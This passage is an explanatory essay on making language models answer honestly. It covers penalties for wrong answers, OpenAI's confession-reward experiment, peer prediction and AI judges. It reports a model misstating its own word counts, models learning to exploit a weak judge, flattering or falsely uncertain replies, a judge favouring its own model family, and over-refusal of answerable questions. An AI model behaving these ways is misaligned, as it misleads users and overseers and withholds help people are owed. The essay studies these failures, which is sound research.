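This is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75. A model that is 80 percent sure should answer, because it would gain 0.2 points on average, but at 70 percent it should abstain, because answering would lose it 0.2. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *k* points, the model should answer when its confidence is above *k* / (1 + *k*).

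| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 points | None |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 9 points | 90% |

The size of the penalty can also change which model looks better. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web access, subtracts one point for each wrong answer. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.57, meaning the model's share of correct answers was 57 percentage points higher than its share of wrong ones. This is slightly below the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

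Such results can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. In an invented example, a cautious model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and 3 percent wrongly, and abstains on the rest. A bold model answers 70 percent correctly and 13 percent wrongly. If a wrong answer loses one point, both models score 0.57. If it loses three, the cautious model scores 0.51 and the bold one 0.31.

Models don't automatically follow the best threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B, without a stated threshold, tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39 percent. That threshold would make sense if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points. When the researchers stated a threshold, Gemma abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it gave too little weight to its own confidence. An extra percentage point of confidence offset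 only about 0.66 percentage points of the threshold.

Instructions to abstain can also make a model too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test in which GPT-4o was told to abstain when it was unsure. It stopped answering questions that it should have declined, but it also declined 10 percent of the questions it could have answered. In both experiments, the researchers changed the models' instructions rather than training them with penalties, so the results don't show how well such training would work.

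Training could at least penalize overconfidence. A model that is 80 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time would lose an average of 0.6 points per answer under the −3 rule. It would score better if it learned to abstain in those cases.

The reward still measures agreement with the answer key, not with the model's beliefs. If the key contains a popular misconception, an honest model that knows better will lose three points for giving the correct answer. A model could also work out that the owner's plan loses money but reply that it can't tell. The scoring rule would treat this false uncertainty as an ordinary abstention and not penalize it. Many personal questions also have no answer key.

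### Rewarding a separate confession

Another approach leaves the ordinary reward in place and asks the model to report on its own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 3, 2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers a request, and developers reward the answer for things such as correctness, helpfulness and style. Developers then send another message asking for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult decisions.

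A separate reward model compares the confession with the answer and scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the confession, so admitting to a broken rule can't reduce the reward for the answer, and an accurate admission earns its own reward. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line". Unlike a real informant, the model can report itself and still keep the reward it earned by misbehaving.

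In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted the words, but the first sentence did not have the 12 words the model claimed. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This figure understates how often misbehavior went unconfessed, because it includes cases in which the model had nothing to confess. If the model misbehaved in 80 percent of cases, it failed to confess to 5.5 percent of its misbehavior, but if it misbehaved in 20 percent, it failed to confess to 22 percent. OpenAI found that most of these failures came from confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not noticed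 its mistake.

#### Training with a judge that the model can fool

OpenAI also trained the model on scores from a weaker judge, for both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its answers scored higher for accuracy with the weak judge but lower with a stronger one. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted to nearly all of its failures.

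OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is usually the easier way to satisfy the judge. To confess, the model can point to the evidence that it broke an instruction, whereas hiding this would require inventing a convincing account that fits the answer. This experiment is encouraging because it shows that training can favor honest reports even when the judge is easy to fool.

The method may not work as well for sycophancy. The judge can count the words in the chef's letter, but it can't tell from a reply praising a business plan what the assistant believed. An assistant that knew about the $20 loss could confess that it had misjudged the plan's finances, or that it had been too brief. Either confession would sound candid and be easy to invent. The tests OpenAI lists covered scheming, exploiting a reward, breaking instructions and making things up, so they don't show how well the method detects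 insincere agreement.

Confessions also reveal dishonesty without preventing it. The owner would still receive the false answer, and someone would have to request the confession and act on it. If developers then trained the model to avoid whatever it confessed to, they could teach it to stop confessing. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept and did not test the method at large scale.

### Rewarding answers that help predict others

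Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers when nobody has an answer key. Researchers developed it for crowdsourcing, where organizers collect answers they can't easily check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models. A judge tries to predict one source's answer before and after seeing another's, and the second source earns a reward if its answer improves the prediction. An honest, informed answer should help because it contains information about the truth, which also affects what other informed sources say.

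For example, suppose that half of all business plans are sound and that two assistants can each tell whether a plan is sound 90 percent of the time. They make their mistakes independently. Before seeing any answers, the judge gives the second assistant a 50 percent chance of calling a plan sound. If the first assistant calls it sound, and the judge assumes that both are honest, the probability rises to:

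0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A common way to score such an improvement is to divide the new probability of the second assistant's actual answer by the old one and take the logarithm. The first assistant then earns ln(0.82 / 0.50) ≈ 0.49 when the two answers match and ln(0.18 / 0.50) ≈ −1.02 when they don't. The table shows its average reward if the owner's opinion is no better than a coin flip.

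| First assistant | Second assistant | Answers match | First assistant's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what it believes | Says what it believes | 82% | 0.22 |
| Says the opposite | Says what it believes | 18% | −0.75 |
| Repeats the owner's opinion | Says what it believes | 50% | −0.26 |
| Repeats the owner's opinion | Repeats the owner's opinion | 100% | 0.49 |

If the second assistant is honest, the first gets the most reward by being honest too. But two flatterers get more reward than two honest assistants, because they always agree. The judge could prevent this by taking the owner's opinion into account before making its first prediction. If it already predicted that both assistants would repeat her opinion, the first assistant's answer would add nothing and get no reward. This works only if the judge is good enough to recognize flattery.

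Models can also share mistakes without flattering anyone. If they learned the same misconception from similar training data, their answers will match and earn a reward. An honest assistant that noticed a problem the others had missed would score poorly on that question. Peer prediction therefore works best when the sources are well informed and don't all make the same mistakes.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that the method evaluates language models effectively and resists deception. The resulting rankings can also be used to train a model by showing it which answers to prefer. This could be especially useful when models know more than the people or systems judging them. But as the example shows, the method could work well with honest peers and still fail with peers that have all learned to please the user.

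### AI judges with written principles

Developers can also write principles for honest answers and have a language model score answers by them. The principles might rule out flattering the user, overstating confidence or misleading with selected facts. The model can score far more answers than human raters could.

But like a human rater, the judge has only the answer to assess unless developers give it other evidence. It learned what honest writing looks like from human writing, and often from further training on human preferences, so it might treat "to be honest" or a small criticism of the logo as evidence of candor. A rule against flattery would not help it recognize false agreement in a neutral tone, so training would then favor that kind of agreement.

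Written principles don't guarantee good judgments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' criteria for social harmony could reward agreement with users who were wrong, and the reward model in the research on Claude conversations did little to discourage disempowering replies. But both served aims besides honesty, so neither shows how a judge that assessed only honesty would behave.

Ren and colleagues found that an AI judge was unreliable when asked directly whether a model's answer under pressure matched its belief. They got better results by having the judge identify the position in each separately and having a program compare them. Breaking a broad question about honesty into narrower ones may help in training too.

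A judge can also favor models like itself. Anthropic asked Claude models to grade transcripts of bad behavior, such as misleading a user, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the author was Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. This bias is too small to matter much for most answers, but it shows that a judge's score can depend on more than the behavior it is grading.

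A model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, as in OpenAI's experiment, so developers need to compare the judge's scores with a more reliable measure throughout training.

None of these tests measures how often a judge with written honesty principles prefers a candid-sounding lie to an honest correction. Researchers could find out by having such a judge score the replies from the proposed study of actual and perceived honesty. They could also show the judge the model's answers to neutral questions. If the model had reported a $20 loss in one of those answers, the judge would have evidence that the model was insincere when it endorsed the plan. Checks on a model's internal activity might provide further evidence of dishonesty, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
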